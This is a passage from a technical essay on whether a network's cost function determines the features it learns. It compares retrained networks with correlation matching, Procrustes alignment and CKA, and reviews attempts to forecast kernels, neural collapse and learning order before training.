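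Training becomes completely lazy in one mathematical limit, where the layers are infinitely wide and the number of training examples stays limited. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that the internal representations in this limit don't depend on the training labels. A network trained to tell cats from elephants would represent photographs internally the same way as one trained on random labels. No real network is infinitely wide, but the limit shows that a network can learn to give the right outputs without learning features for the task.

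How much a network's features change during training is also a poor guide to how useful they are. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. They used a standard measure of internal change, which compares the network's gradients before and after training, and found about the same amount in both cases. The network with shuffled labels could not have learned anything useful about the classes, so a large internal change does not prove that a network has found meaningful features.

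Göring and colleagues also trained networks without convolutions on an artificial task. The measure of internal change differed clearly between true and shuffled labels. When they multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared, but the error on new examples stayed about the same. Networks can therefore perform about equally well on new data after measurably different amounts of internal change. This is limited evidence about features, since a single number for the whole network doesn't show which features differ. Simon and colleagues note that fully lazy networks often need more training examples than rich ones, so the choice between them can also affect accuracy.

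### Fixing every setting

One objection is that training is an ordinary calculation. Repeating a run with the same images, image order, architecture, initial weights, optimizer and cost function gives the same kernels. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors, but software can usually prevent this. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can write down every equation in the process and record every weight.

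The objection is correct, so features are predictable in principle. In the example with two inputs, someone who knows that the weights start at (1, −1) can predict that they will be (2, 0) when the cost reaches 0.127. But this prediction depends on the starting point and the optimizer as well as the cost. The cost is only one of the choices that together determine the features.

Even if we know every choice that goes into a network with millions of weights, the only general way to find out which features it will learn is to train it. Simon and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from complexity rather than hidden information, and that theory can still predict some overall properties. Halverson adds that no draw of initial weights is more correct than another, so a theory should describe all the networks that different draws produce. We would learn little about the architecture or the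 task from a feature that appears with only one seed, so researchers retrain networks and compare the results.

### Adding features to the cost

Another objection is that the cost doesn't have to depend only on the outputs. Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity of channels by adding a term for it to the cost. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) combines a term for classification with a second term for modelling what the images look like. How much the networks rely on shape varies with the weight of the second term, at least on the test with conflicting shapes and textures that Burgert and Kim criticize. So the cost does affect the features, and a designer can try changing it to get different ones.

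Concept bottleneck models go further and name the features in advance. One layer has a unit for each of a list of concepts, such as "yellow beak" or "striped wing", and people mark in every training image which concepts are present. The network computes the class from these units alone. The cost has a term for the class and one for each concept:

L = L(class) + λ · Σ L(concept)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. A unit that does not match the marks for its concept raises the cost even when the class is right.

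This is an exception to the underdetermination argument. The designer can say before training that a certain unit will respond to yellow beaks, and can check this on new images. But someone has to know which concepts matter and label them, much as the physicists in Spielman and Zwolak's study had to choose their measurements in advance. The layers before the bottleneck have no such labels, so the cost function determines their features no more than it does in any other network.

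A unit trained to detect a named concept may still detect something else. Suppose we give the cat-and-elephant network a unit for "cat's outline", with weights v₁ on the outline and v₂ on the fur, and train it on correct labels for the outline. In every training photograph, the fur matches those labels too. The concept's cost therefore depends only on v₁ + v₂, so a unit that responds only to fur can have the same cost as one that responds to the outline. Adding photographs of hairless cats would make these costs differ, because they combine a cat's outline with bare, wrinkled skin. The same photographs would also make the costs of using outline and fur differ in the original network, which has no concept term in its cost.

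## Retraining a network to see which features recur

The cost function doesn't determine which features a network learns, so training the same network again can show how much they depend on chance. The experimenter keeps the architecture, images, cost function and optimizer the same, changes only the random seed, and compares the trained networks. A feature that appears in every run probably depends little on the seed, so it might be predictable from the other settings. If a feature appears in only one run out of ten, nobody can reliably predict it without knowing the seed.

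Channel numbers are arbitrary, so it is useless to compare channel 17 in one run with channel 17 in another. Researchers have to match the corresponding channels first or use a measure that doesn't depend on their order.

### Comparing two layers

The most direct method is to match channels by correlation. The experimenter runs the same images through both networks and calculates the correlation, over all images and positions, between every channel of a layer in one network and every channel of a layer in the other. The experimenter can then match each channel to the one it correlates with most, even if several channels share a match, or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

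Matching can fail when two networks hold the same information in different directions. Here are the values of two channels in each network for four photographs, before ReLU:

```
               network A                network B
            channel 1  channel 2     channel 1  channel 2

pale cat        1          1            1.41       0
dark cat        1         -1            0         -1.41
pale car       -1          1            0          1.41
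dark car       -1         -1           -1.41       0
```

In network A, channel 1 separates cats from cars and channel 2 separates pale from dark. In network B, channel 1 responds most to the pale cat and channel 2 to the pale car, so an inspector who labels channels by their top photographs would label B's channels differently from A's. Every correlation between a channel of A and a channel of B is 0.71 or −0.71, so no channel has an exact partner. Yet B is A rotated by 45 degrees. Its first channel is 0.71 times the sum of A's channels, and its second is 0.71 times their difference (channel 2 minus channel 1).

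In wider layers, the best correlation can be even lower. A channel that mixes four uncorrelated channels in equal parts has a correlation of 0.5 with each, and one that mixes nine has a correlation of 0.33.

Finding the best rotation is known as the Procrustes problem. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, write it as

minimize E‖Qφ(x) − φ′(x)‖² over all Q with QᵀQ = I

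where φ(x) and φ′(x) are the lists of channel values for image x in the two networks, E is the average over images, and Q is a rotation that may include a reflection. A known formula gives the solution directly. In the example, the remaining error is 0.

The same rotation converts the next layer's weights from one network to the other. If a channel in that layer has weights of 1 and 0 in network A, it outputs the value of the "cat" feature. Its counterpart in network B needs weights of 0.71 and −0.71 to give the same output, so someone comparing the raw weights would wrongly conclude that the two channels do different things. First-layer kernels don't have this problem because both networks receive the same pixels.

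Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the layers without finding a rotation. For each network, it subtracts every channel's mean, then takes two images, multiplies their values channel by channel and adds the products. In both networks above, the pale cat scores 2 with itself, 0 with the dark cat and −2 with the dark car. Doing this for all pairs of images gives a grid K for one network and a grid L for the other, and

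CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of images i and j. The two grids in the example are identical, so CKA is 1, its maximum. A high CKA therefore doesn't mean that a list of channel labels written for one network will fit the other.

### Matching channels in retrained AlexNets

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different initial weights. They used AlexNet's architecture without the division between two processors that accompanied its colour split. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues then used the whole validation set to look for each channel's best match in another run.

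| Convolutional layer | Channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

Some channels had nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst first-layer matches had correlations of about 0.3. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since at that correlation one channel accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

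A channel without a partner in another network may still correspond to a group of channels there. One network might use six channels for faces and another five, which would leave one of the six unpaired. To test for such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of channels in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to 0. In the second layer, the predictions used an average of 2.5 channels, and their error was about 5% higher than without the penalty. In the first layer, they used an average of 4.7 channels, and the error was about 38% higher. So some of the apparent differences between runs come from the same small set of features being divided differently among channels.

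Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting procedure had failed. The 92% figure therefore shows that single channels rarely match in the fourth layer, but not that the networks represent different things.

### Comparing distances between images

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared networks without matching their channels. They trained ten networks in each of two small architectures on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. Within each architecture, accuracy varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points. For each layer, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of 1,000 test images, which gives 499,500 distances. They measured consistency as the squared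 correlation between two networks' lists of distances.

The first layers were highly consistent, but consistency fell with depth, to 71% in one architecture and 44% in the other. The 44% came from a layer with ten channels, as many as there are classes, so it probably reflects the class scores more than hidden features. Ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet were least consistent in the first fully connected layer, at 62%.

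Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on completely separate images of the same classes. This reduced consistency between the networks' deeper layers by about as much as changing the initial weights did.

Distances between classes were much more consistent across the networks than distances between individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each class and compared the distances between these averages, consistency in the layer that had scored 44% rose to 88%. The runs mostly matched on whether cats are closer to dogs than to trucks, for example, but arranged the individual cats differently. This makes sense because a network can separate cats from dogs without placing any two particular cats close together.

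The networks became less alike as they trained. Consistency in the last layer was highest after the first pass through the images and fell as accuracy rose. After about 50 passes, each network had settled into its own arrangement. Dropout, which sets random activations to 0 during training, reduced the differences between networks. A dropout rate of 60% raised the last layer's consistency from 44% to 65%.

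The choice of distance measure matters about as much. The 44% comes from correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall size. With Euclidean distance, the same layer in the same networks scored 74%, so a consistency figure means little without the distance measure used to compute it.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Differences between channels might not matter if the networks always gave the same answers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tests whether they do, using 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differ only in their random seed. The researchers measured the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, heavily altered photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

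| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, a run two standard deviations above the average would score 24.5%, and a run two standard deviations below it would score 14.9%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on altered ones, so the run with the best validation accuracy would not reliably be the most robust.

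Two runs gave different answers for an average of 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Each network is wrong on about a quarter of ordinary photographs, so if their mistakes were unrelated, only one of the two would be wrong on about 37% of them. Since the runs disagreed on only 16%, they must make many of the same errors.

The same problem appeared in a medical system. The researchers trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random initialization in the final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from that camera type did not easily explain the difference.

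These tests show that networks that perform similarly on the usual test set can behave differently on other data, which a hospital with a new camera would need to know. They don't identify the features behind the different answers.

### Features that appear in different architectures

Some features recur even when the architecture changes. *Zoom In* reports finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model the researchers had carefully examined. It also proposes, as a speculative claim, that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks.

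*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a broader search across eight vision models. Three were ResNet-50 networks, one trained with class labels, one with text, and one with neither. The others included transformers and image generators. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images, ran them through the other models, and correlated the activation maps. They kept a pair of channels if each was among the other's five best matches, then looked for channels with matches in every model compared.

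They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, outlines and the colour red. Finding any is notable because the models were built and trained so differently. But the last stage of a ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels, so most channels don't correspond to any of these concepts. The method can also pair channels that are only weakly correlated if neither has better matches.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the matching, which keeps only mutual best matches, to transformers of different sizes. Larger networks had more shared units, but the number grew only in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units would have about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would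 fall by about 60%. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches, which suggests that the shared units result from training and not from the matching procedure.

The shared units also tended to be more selective than the others. Dravid and colleagues suggest that networks represent important features in separate units, which can recur in other networks, and combine less important features in ways that vary between networks. If the same is true of convolutional networks, which they did not test, a polysemantic channel is less likely to have a counterpart after retraining than a channel with one clear meaning.

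### Whether larger networks converge

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable, even if some process images and others text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that much of the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure it.

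Two effects can inflate similarity scores between networks. First, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between layers, is above 0 even for unrelated layers, and this chance level rises with the number of channels relative to the number of images. Larger networks usually have wider layers, so they look more similar. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 10 layers each offer 100 comparisons, while two with 40 each offer 1,600, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

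To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one network's results, so that its activations for a cat might be paired with the other network's activations for a bridge. They repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, on many shuffles and find the score τ that only about 5% of them exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. They set negative results to 0. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

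They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's performance.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The last measure counts how many of the ten images closest to a given image are the same in both networks. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the number of channels. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models are becoming more similar in which images are neighbours, but not in how far apart the images are. The remaining correlation of 0.45 for CKA is not negligible, but they found no systematic rise in the corrected scores as the models grew.

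These results compare vision models with language models, not retrained copies of a convolutional network, but the bias in CKA can also affect a comparison of two copies trained from different seeds. With the same 1,000 images, a layer with 2,048 channels will look more alike across runs by chance than one with 64, so an uncorrected comparison could hide a real decline in similarity with depth.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that networks trained on the same dataset did not seem to converge to a single solution. Networks from the same family, with similar architectures and training, were substantially more alike than networks from different families.

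### What carries over to a retrained copy

Suppose an inspector has labelled the channels of one network, and a colleague then retrains it from new random weights. The inspector can expect most first-layer channels to have a counterpart, though some will be loose matches, and the classes to have a similar arrangement in the deeper layers. A label on a single deep channel needs a fresh search:

1. Run at least 1,000 varied images through both networks and record the labelled channel's activations in the old one.
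2. Correlate them with every channel in the same layer of the new network.
3. Shuffle the images and repeat, to see how high the best correlation gets by chance.
4. If one channel stands out, test the label on new photographs, including some that activate the channel only moderately. If none does, try predicting the old channel from a weighted sum of a few new ones, and check the prediction on images not used to fit it.

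Picking the best of many correlations inflates the result, especially when there are few images. If the layer has 256 unrelated channels with roughly bell-shaped activations, and the inspector uses one value per image, the best correlation will typically be about 0.6 with 20 images and 0.09 with 1,000.

Ablation results from the old network can't be assumed to hold for the new one, even when their features match well, because the new network may have two channels for beds where the old one had one. The inspector should repeat the ablation and any tests on altered images or images from new equipment.

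Labels are more likely to remain valid if the retrained network starts from the old weights than if training starts again from scratch. Mehrer and colleagues' networks each kept their own arrangement once it had settled. But those networks continued training on the same images, and new images could still change what a channel responds to.

Claims about an architecture, such as "this network learns a face detector", require training runs with several random seeds. Finding the detector in all five of five runs is encouraging, but a feature that appears in only 55% of runs would still appear in all five about 5% of the time. With ten runs, a feature that appears in 74% of runs would appear in all ten about 5% of the time.

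## Forecasting features before training

Someone who has trained a network can often predict what the first layer of a retrained copy will contain. Forecasting features without a trained example is harder, because only the images, labels, architecture, loss function and optimizer are known. Researchers have had the most success predicting the shapes of kernels and the least predicting what deep channels respond to.

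### Striped kernels from photographs alone

In 1996, sixteen years before AlexNet, Bruno Olshausen and David Field calculated a set of patterns that look much like the striped kernels in its first layer. They used patches of greyscale nature photographs, with no labels and no convolutional network. Their method, sparse coding, describes each patch as a sum of patterns and adjusts the patterns to minimize

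E = Σₚ (I(p) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(p))² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

Here I(p) is the brightness of pixel p, φᵢ is a pattern, aᵢ is its strength in the patch, S is a penalty on nonzero strengths, and λ is the penalty's weight. A sparse autoencoder makes the same trade-off with activations instead of pixels. The penalty favours patterns that are unnecessary for describing most patches but account for much of a patch where they occur. In photographs, these patterns are short pieces of edge at various angles and widths.

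Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to try to explain cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Simon and colleagues cite the similar kernels in convolutional networks as a case where an idea from neuroscience predicts deep learning surprisingly well. But sparse coding predicts only the general appearance of these kernels. It doesn't predict how many kernels AlexNet will have at each angle, and when applied to greyscale patches it can't predict AlexNet's coloured kernels. The prediction also depends on the kind of image, which may be one reason Nielsen's network for handwritten digits has no Gabor filters.

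### Kernel shapes in deeper layers

Guth and Ménard looked for regular shapes beyond the first layer. They trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet with kernels enlarged to 7 × 7, and treated each slice of each kernel as a list of 49 weights. For each pair of positions in a slice, they multiplied the two weights and averaged the product over all the slices in a layer. The eigenvectors of the resulting 49 × 49 matrix are the patterns that best summarize the layer's slices, and each eigenvalue measures how much its pattern contributes.

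From the second layer on, every layer had nearly the same leading eigenvectors, though they widened slightly with depth. The layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues. Similar patterns appeared with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Even a network trained on random labels had the same patterns, slightly distorted. We can therefore forecast these patterns without knowing what the network will classify, but for the same reason we can't explain from them how it tells a cat from a dog.

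Part of this regularity would appear in almost any set of kernels. Take slices with three positions in a row, and suppose that each slice is as common as its mirror image. The table of averages then has the form

```
a  b  c
b  d  b
c  b  a
```

The vector −1, 0, 1 is an eigenvector whatever the four numbers are, so finding this edge detector would show only that the slices have no left-right bias. The other two eigenvectors have the form 1, t, 1, where t depends on what the network has learned. Symmetry determines less about the eigenvectors of larger kernels, so it can't explain the whole set by itself. Still, recurring eigenvectors are weaker evidence than recurring kernels, because a layer can combine the same patterns in many ways.

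*CNN Filter DB* (2022) supports this with a much larger collection of more than 1.4 billion 3 × 3 kernels from hundreds of trained networks. It reports that the kernels are fairly similar across datasets, architectures and tasks. The most specialized kernels are in the last layers, so a forecast based on typical shapes should be least reliable there.

### Replacing thousands of kernels with eight

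Some networks make kernel shapes easier to study by separating spatial filtering from channel mixing. A depthwise-separable layer applies one small kernel to each channel separately, then uses a pointwise layer to form weighted sums of the channels at each position. With 96 input and 96 output channels and 7 × 7 kernels, an ordinary layer has 451,584 weights, while the separated version has 4,704 for the kernels and 9,216 for the mixing.

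Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that depthwise kernels remain generic at every depth. They found that kernels trained on one dataset also worked well when frozen and used in networks for other datasets. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee and colleagues (2025) reduce the set to eight kernels. They trained an autoencoder to compress each kernel to a single number, then decoded a range of these numbers into candidate shapes. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an ImageNet classifier, they replaced every kernel with the closest candidate and removed the least important candidates one at a time. Accuracy held steady until eight remained.

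Four of the eight filters compare neighbouring pixels in one of the four directions, two make wider comparisons from left to right and from top to bottom, one sharpens the image and one blurs it. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) show in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* that formulas from scale-space theory describe these filters well. The theory is decades older than ConvNeXt. It starts from requirements for a vision system, such as treating all positions and sizes alike, and derives Gaussian blurs and their derivatives as the natural first operations on an image.

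One of the wider comparisons starts from a discrete bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, whose five central values are about 0.05, 0.21, 0.47, 0.21 and 0.05. At each position, subtracting the value on the right from the value on the left and dividing by 2 gives −0.10, −0.21, 0, 0.21, 0.10, a smoother version of the edge detector −1, 0, 1. Multiplying this row by a second bell curve, running from top to bottom, gives the full kernel.

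Lindeberg and colleagues tested these idealized kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny.

| Depthwise kernels | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned as usual | 82.79% |
| Eight master key filters, frozen during training | 82.70% |
| Eight idealized kernels, frozen during training | 82.55% |
| Eight idealized kernels, with trainable widths | 82.61% |
| Idealized kernels put into a trained network, with no further training | 65.70% |

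The first four figures are averages over three runs. With the frozen idealized kernels, accuracy was a quarter of a percentage point lower, or about 125 of the 50,000 validation images. Eight shapes from an old theory are therefore enough for this network, as long as the other weights can adapt to them.

The drop to 65.70% shows that the idealized kernels are not close copies of the learned ones, even after Lindeberg and colleagues fitted a scale and an offset to each of the network's 6,624 kernels. The offset can change what a kernel detects. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) does not respond to a uniformly bright patch, but adding 1 to each value gives (0, 1, 2), which does.

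The experiment also relied heavily on hindsight. The researchers chose the eight formulas after seeing the learned shapes and fitted the widths to those shapes. They assigned kernels to channels by examining a fully trained network, and they started the remaining weights from pretrained values. A real forecast would have to fix all of this before anyone trained a network on similar images.

Scale-space theory also doesn't predict how often each kernel will appear. Lindeberg and colleagues matched 4,176 of the 6,624 channels to the blur, 705 to the wide comparison from top to bottom and 154 to the one from left to right. The theory treats all directions alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between the last two counts. That difference might have the same cause as weight banding, the horizontal stripes that appear in some networks with global average pooling, but the experiment didn't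 test this.

### Why the mixing of channels remains unforecast

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has about 325,000 weights in its depthwise kernels and about 26 million in its pointwise layers, which mix channels. Most of the learning probably happens in this mixing. Guth and Ménard cite an experiment by Cazenavette and colleagues (2022) in which networks with spatial kernels frozen at their random starting values performed about as well as fully trained ones. This also weakens the ConvNeXt evidence, because high accuracy with eight frozen kernels shows that these shapes are sufficient, but random kernels, which the comparison doesn't include, might have done almost as well.

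Mixing weights are hard to compare, let alone forecast, because the channels they combine differ from one training run to the next. To compare them, Guth and Ménard first align two networks' activations with a Procrustes rotation. They also fix the spatial kernels to the recurring eigenvectors, so that the networks differ only in their mixing weights.

The table for mixing also has much less data for each number to be estimated. In a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the spatial table for 7 × 7 kernels has 1,225 distinct entries, and 262,144 slices contribute to each average. The table for mixing has 131,328 distinct entries, and only 512 output channels contribute. With so few output channels, random weights alone produce eigenvalues of up to about four times the starting variance of the weights. Guth and Ménard therefore set smaller eigenvalues to 0 and shrink the larger ones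 before comparing networks.

After these corrections, they report that networks trained on different sets of natural images have similar mixing patterns well beyond the first few layers, though the similarity is weaker than for spatial kernels. A trained network can therefore help forecast some of the mixing in another one. But a mixing pattern is a list of perhaps 512 numbers, and its meaning depends on every channel that feeds into it. To derive such a pattern before any training, we would need to know which combinations of edges and textures distinguish the classes. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values, a task people use deep learning for because they can't write the function themselves.

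### The geometry of the last layer

Researchers can forecast how a network will arrange the classes in its final hidden layer from little more than the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues described this arrangement, called neural collapse, in 2020. Late in training, the activations for all training images of a class gather tightly around their average. Subtracting the overall average from each class average gives vectors that have equal lengths and are equally far apart.

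We can calculate the angle between them. Let C be the number of classes, r the length of each direction and c the cosine between any two. The directions add up to zero because we subtracted the overall average, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

Cr² + C(C − 1)r²c = 0

and therefore c = −1/(C − 1). Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten have a cosine of about −0.11, an angle of 96 degrees. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the cosine is −0.001 and the angle is barely more than 90 degrees. This last forecast is hard to distinguish from chance, because random directions in a layer with 2,048 channels would typically be within about a degree of 90 too. With so many classes, the tight clustering is a more informative test than the angle.

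According to Simon and colleagues, later work explains the arrangement as the one that minimizes cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. The usual proofs assume that each image's final activations can take any values and that every class has the same number of images. They don't use the content of the images, so one can't tell from the result which image properties separate the classes.

Suppose one network distinguishes cats from elephants by their outlines and another by their skin. If both collapse completely, the average for cats will be 180 degrees from the average for elephants in each network. A network that memorized random labels could have the same arrangement. In a network with more classes, complete collapse would put "cat" as far from "dog" as from "truck". Mehrer and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on which classes are closer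 together, so the networks they studied had probably not collapsed completely, at least for test images.

### Which patterns a network learns first

Forecasting the order of learning requires more information about the data. In 2014, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations that describe how deep linear networks learn. These networks have several layers but no activation functions, so they can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. But their training is more complicated than that of a single layer, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other.

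In the simplest case, an input passes through a weight a and then a weight b. Let s be the strength of the relationship that the network has to learn, so the cost is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which has the solution

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

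where u₀ is the starting value and t is the number of steps times the step size. Progress is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s.

A network with many inputs and outputs has several such relationships, called modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the labels. A mode's strength is a singular value of the table of correlations between inputs and labels. Under suitable conditions, each mode follows the equation above independently of the others. Suppose one mode separates animals from vehicles with s = 3, another separates cats from dogs with s = 1, and both start at 0.001.

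| Training time t | Animals or vehicles (s = 3) | Cats or dogs (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

The stronger mode is half learned at t = 1.33 and the weaker one at t = 3.45. These separate stages come from having more than one layer. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both modes, starting from zero, would be half learned at t = 0.69. Smaller initial weights move the stages further apart. When the modes start at 0.0001, they are half learned at t = 1.72 and t = 4.61.

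These forecasts are exact only for a network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights that line up with the modes. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. A cat can also appear almost anywhere in a picture, so the brightness of any one pixel is very weak evidence of whether there is a cat. The correlations between pixels and labels may therefore contain little of the information a convolutional network eventually uses. Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first, which fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favour features that are easy to extract. To forecast a convolutional network's features from this tendency, someone would have to identify the network's modes in advance.

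A recent result gives the learned features themselves, although for only one step of training. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate how the similarities between images change in each layer of an extremely wide linear network. Let K be the grid of similarities between the input images, y the list of labels, n the number of images and η the step size. After one step, the grid in layer ℓ is

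K + (η²d/n²) · K y yᵀ K, with d = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

The factor d is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 14 in the third. For example, suppose two images have labels +1 and −1, each has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, and the step size is 2. In the first layer, the grid of similarities becomes 2, −1 in the top row and −1, 2 in the bottom row, so the cosine between the images falls from 0 to −0.5. In the third layer, the cosine falls to −14/15, or about −0.93.

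Everything in this formula is available before training. Bhandarkar and Hanin also calculate when the new features improve predictions on artificial data. If the input data vary equally in all directions, or vary most in a direction unrelated to the labels, the new features can't do better than a well-tuned method that keeps the original ones. They help only when the input data vary strongly along a direction related to the labels and the labels aren't too noisy. Photographs may have this structure, but the calculation covers neither convolutions nor ReLU, and one training step is a tiny part of ordinary training.

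### A formula that needs the trained network

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule, the neural feature ansatz, that applies to networks with activation functions. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution.) Simon and colleagues write it for the first layer as

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

where W₁ contains the first layer's weights, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels of image x, E is the average over images and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side measures which combinations of pixels the first layer responds to most strongly. The right side measures which combinations affect the output most.

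Suppose a trained network receives two pixels and outputs 2(x₂ − x₁). The gradient is (−2, 2) for every image, so the right side of the rule is a table with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4). The left side can have this form only if the weights of every first-layer channel are a multiple of (−1, 1). In this case, the rule correctly implies that each channel compares the two pixels.

The rule is approximate, but Simon and colleagues report that it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of W₁ᵀW₁ very accurately, and that similar rules hold in deeper layers. There is only a partial explanation of why it works. The rule uses gradients from the trained network, whose weights can already be inspected directly, so it does not provide a forecast by itself. If a smaller model trained on the same images gave similar gradients, the rule could forecast the larger network's first layer. The forecast's accuracy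 would depend on how closely the two models match.

Even with the right gradients, the rule doesn't determine individual channels. Rotating a layer's channels into new mixtures changes W₁ to QW₁, where Q is a rotation, but W₁ᵀW₁ stays the same because QᵀQ = I. So a layer with one clear feature per channel can satisfy the rule just as well as a layer whose channels are all polysemantic.

### The dispute over a predictive theory

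Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to make precise, testable predictions about averages over many weights and images, much as a theory of gases predicts pressure without tracking every molecule.

Some aspects of training are predictable. The test loss of large networks falls along a power law as model size, data and computation increase, so developers can estimate it from small training runs. Theory also shows how to scale a network's settings with its width, so developers can find a good step size on a small network and use it on a much wider one. When gradient descent uses all the training images in every step, the sharpness of the cost (its greatest curvature in any direction) typically rises to about 2 divided by the step size, or 100 for a step size of 0.02, and stays there.

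None of these forecasts covers what a channel will detect. The power laws also can't yet be derived from first principles. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory reliably predicts their exponents for realistic networks before someone measures them.

They also answer several objections. One is that decades of work would already have produced a theory if one existed. They reply that successful deep networks are fairly recent, experiments on them take few resources, and many more researchers now work on the problem. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that the effort will succeed. They also respond to the objection that current theories cover only very simple systems, arguing that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. The method for choosing step sizes supports this.

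A more serious objection is that a theory of weights and averages can't explain the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues compare their approach to physics and the study of features and circuits to biology, and expect both to be necessary. They concede that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Whether a network will learn a face detector is such a question, so the theory could succeed by its own standards and still not answer it.

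Others object that we need a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that this is half the task and list it among the open problems. Researchers know some general properties of natural images, for example that a few edges can describe a small patch. But they don't have a mathematical description of photographs that they could use to predict which properties a network will use to recognize its classes.

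The paper also lists the definition of "feature" as an open problem. Simon and colleagues write that everyone agrees feature learning requires, at a minimum, that a network's hidden activations change during training. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) show that whether a network seems to learn features can depend on the measure used. They analyse a network with one hidden layer and no convolutions, in a limit where the layer's width and the number of training examples are both large. Its average predictions have the same form as those of a method with fixed features, apart from a change of scale, so the network seems to learn no features when judged by these predictions alone.

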